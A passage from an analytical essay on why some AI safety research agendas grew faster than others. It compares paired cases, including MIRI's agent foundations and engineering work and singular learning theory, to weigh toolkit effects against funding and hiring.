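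The causes also affect each other. Standard software makes experiments faster, faster experiments produce results that funders can see, and funding pays for better software. So a statistical adjustment for funding would also remove part of the toolkit's effect. The table leaves out agendas that disappeared before anyone counted them, and some of those may have had standard toolkits.

A few pairs of cases hold more of the conditions fixed. Agent foundations and the engineering programme were both at MIRI and had the same donors and leaders, and MIRI kept much of its work on both private. But their toolkits differed, and MIRI hired engineers faster than mathematicians. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, and it supports the toolkit claim. However, MIRI was also trying much harder to hire engineers, so part of the difference was its own choice.

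Sparse coding and weak-to-strong generalization both use ordinary machine learning, and they had the same estimated size in 2024. A year later, the estimate had risen for sparse coding and fallen for weak-to-strong generalization. The toolkit can't explain that difference, but the loss of OpenAI's team could explain much of it.

Singular learning theory (SLT) and the learning-theoretic agenda both use mathematics that few people know, publish openly, and were tiny in 2023. SLT grew far more, and only SLT had a tool that engineers could use. But SLT's tool and its first money arrived in the same year, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The money came partly through personal connections. The people who recommended the first grant included Evan Hubinger, whose MATS stream Jesse Hoogland had trained in, and MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd (Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026)).

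Resolution may soon provide a better comparison than any of these. It is hiring for singular learning theory, heuristic arguments and agent foundations at similar salaries and with money from the same grant. If all three grow at about the same rate, a lack of money was probably the main constraint. If Resolution still struggles to fill its agent foundations posts but fills the others, the toolkit or the slowness of the work would be a more likely constraint. The comparison would require Resolution to publish how many people applied and were hired for each agenda, because growth rates could also differ if its leaders opened more posts in one than in another.
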